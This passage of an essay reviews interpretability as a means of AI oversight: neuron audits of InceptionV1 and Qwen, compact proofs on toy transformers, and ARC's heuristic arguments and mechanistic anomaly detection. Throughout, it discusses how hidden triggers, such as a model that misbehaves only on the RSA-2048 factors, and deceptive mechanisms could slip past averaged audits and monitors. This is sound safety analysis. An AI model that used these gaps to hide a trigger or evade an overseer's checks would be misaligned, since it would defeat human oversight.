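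According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, Cammarata found that the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a sharp V shape that opens outward. Fox faces and some rising flames also activate it, while rounded shapes suppress it. He also cut one of the network's layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it. The ten neurons responded to broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to mix unrelated things, each of the ten should have responded to many unrelated things instead.

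The audits use AI agents to test descriptions of neurons. One agent studies when a neuron is active, looks at its connections and writes a description. Another agent sees only the description and writes new text that should activate the neuron, along with similar text that shouldn't. In a test of 200 randomly chosen neurons, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, counting only those the researchers could evaluate properly, compared with 11% of the texts meant not to. Some of the new texts activated a neuron more strongly than anything the researchers had found in more than ten billion tokens of ordinary text.

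This test is demanding because an agent can't pass it by making up a plausible story about examples it has already seen. But it only tests whether the description is right about the cases it covers. If a neuron also responds to something the description leaves out, neither agent has any reason to write text that includes it. DeepTech notes that a description can predict many new examples without covering everything the neuron does.

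In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's "experts", the sub-networks among which it divides its work. The model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. An AI judge given a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But they accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

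The rare second role matters most to an overseer, and an average can't rule it out. Suppose a model's loss is 2, and removing weak activations raises it to 12 on one token in a million, where a hidden trigger appears. The model now behaves completely differently when the trigger appears, but its average loss has risen by only 0.0005%, too little to notice beside a rise of 2.9%.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes much the same objection to the choice of text. Since reverse-engineering is meant to anticipate surprising behavior, the essay suggests trying jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. Until somebody does, Goodfire's results are good evidence about how neurons behave on the text it used, and a weaker guide to the situations that worry an auditor.

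Model size further complicates inspection. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which fits the view that bigger networks are tidier, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons to begin with. An auditor's work depends on the number of neurons to be read, so the lower share doesn't shorten it.

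Cammarata acknowledges much of this, calling the audits preliminary and saying that the percentages depend on how far researchers count weak activations and on what they regard as one job. There is less evidence for the claim about the very largest models than the headline suggests. The essay includes one graph from a trillion-parameter model, and Henry quotes its description of that graph as "a hand-picked slice" and its statement that full audits at that scale had not begun.

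Other researchers were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, while Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may refer to different things, in which case they wouldn't contradict each other. An engineer could know what nearly every component on a circuit board does and still have very little idea what the machine does with them. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

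### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof would avoid the question of what the auditors missed. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to build one from the reverse-engineered mechanism of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list.

One way to prove how accurately a network finds the largest number in a list is to run it on every possible list. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each extra number multiplies the work by 64, so checking every list of ten would be infeasible. Understanding the network's mechanism can reduce this work. Roughly, the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof based on this mechanism can compare numbers two at a time, which takes only 64², or 4,096, comparisons, and then extend the results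 to whole lists.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method in general terms. Researchers write a program V that takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E:

V(θ, E) = b, where the network's true accuracy is at least b.

A good explanation gives a high bound b with little computation. A bad one makes the proof slow or the bound weak, but it can't make the bound false, because the program checks everything against the actual weights. This is an advantage over a description of a neuron, which can be persuasive and wrong. The method also gives researchers a measure of understanding on which a merely plausible explanation can't easily score well.

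The difficulty comes from what the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads the alternatives by 5 points, and the explanation omits 100 small effects, each of which could shift the lead by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the effects vary independently, their total will typically be about 1 or less, and the network will almost always be right. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all 100 effects reduce the lead, by a total of 10, so the proof fails even though the network works. Gross and colleagues identified this accumulation of small, patternless errors as a key obstacle.

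Their networks had a single layer with attention and no MLPs, so they lacked the neurons that Cammarata studies. *Evaluating Explanations* names later work by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. The 2024 work used networks with one hidden layer, trained on group operations, which generalize addition and multiplication. These are still toy problems with exactly defined right answers. For a language model, the overseer would first need a mathematical definition of a dangerous output. Even then, a bound on accuracy wouldn't be enough, since a model proved to be right 99.9% of the time could have all its failures in the cases that matter.

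### Settling for a reasoned estimate

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing the worst-case guarantee with a heuristic one about the typical case. ARC, which Christiano founded, had been developing heuristic arguments of this kind. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed making estimates by treating quantities as unrelated, then revising the estimates when someone points out a connection.

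Suppose that a model does something harmful only when two internal conditions hold at once, and that each holds on one input in 10,000. From this alone, one can prove only that both hold on at most one input in 10,000, because they might always coincide. Someone making a heuristic argument would assume that the conditions are independent and multiply the probabilities to get one in 100 million. Over a billion uses, the proven upper limit is 100,000 harmful acts, while the heuristic estimate is ten. A million ordinary tests would probably reveal none, so the overseer learns something from the estimate that testing wouldn't show.

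But if somebody notices that both conditions tend to hold when the model is administering a server, the estimate has to rise. A reasonable heuristic argument can be overturned by a connection that nobody had considered, and the worry about a deceptive model is that it contains such a connection. A heuristic argument therefore gives weaker assurance than a proof.

ARC hoped to use these arguments for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, the predictor normally forecasts a video of a diamond because the diamond will stay where it is. Researchers would find an explanation for these forecasts during training. If a new plan led to the same video because a thief had tampered with the camera, that explanation would no longer account for the forecast, and the system would raise an alarm. Researchers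 would not need to locate the predictor's concept of a diamond or train an honest reporter.

In principle, this approach also lets an overseer block a dangerous output without knowing what triggers it. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Its good behavior in training depends on a check for those factors that always fails. When the check succeeds, the explanation of its earlier behavior no longer applies, which alerts the overseer. The method is therefore a safeguard during use and doesn't certify beforehand that a model is safe. It works only if the alarm comes before the harm. It also needs a way to distinguish sinister reasons from merely new ones, since a power cut or a new brand of camera might also set off the alarm. And if thieves had fooled the camera in some of the training examples, the explanation of normal forecasts could include tampering.

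In ARC's work on a related problem, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small transformers, with one, two or four layers, would produce outputs too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. Methods that steered the search toward inputs likely to produce the rare output did better than methods that extrapolated from activations on normal inputs, and both beat plain sampling. This is a little discouraging for heuristic arguments, because extrapolation was closer to what those arguments are meant to do.

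The test cases for complete explanations are even smaller. In early 2026, Hilton introduced AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a challenge for researchers who want to explain a whole network. Kimi K3, one of the models in Cammarata's essay, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly two billion times as many.
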